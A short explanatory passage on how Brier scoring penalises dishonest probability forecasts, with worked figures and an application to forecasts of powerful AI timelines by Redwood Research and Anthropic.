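Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to be honest, whatever their stake in the answer. A common method is the Brier score, which penalises forecasters by the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone privately thinks an AI milestone has a 30% chance of happening within a year and says so, their expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 60% to impress a donor raises it to 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30.

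The higher penalty will deter them only if somebody cares about the score, so a funder would have to consider it when renewing a forecasting grant. The funder would also need questions that resolve quickly and have clear answers. Redwood Research wanted predictions like that from Anthropic, which had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without defining it precisely or saying what should happen before then. If no such system arrives, Redwood's 6% forecast will get a penalty of 0.0036, while a 60% forecast would get 0.36. But one question can't distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, and someone who predicts next year's coding tools well may still be wrong about when AGI arrives. A funder would need dozens of scored forecasts from each group before it could sensibly use them to decide whose AGI timelines to trust.
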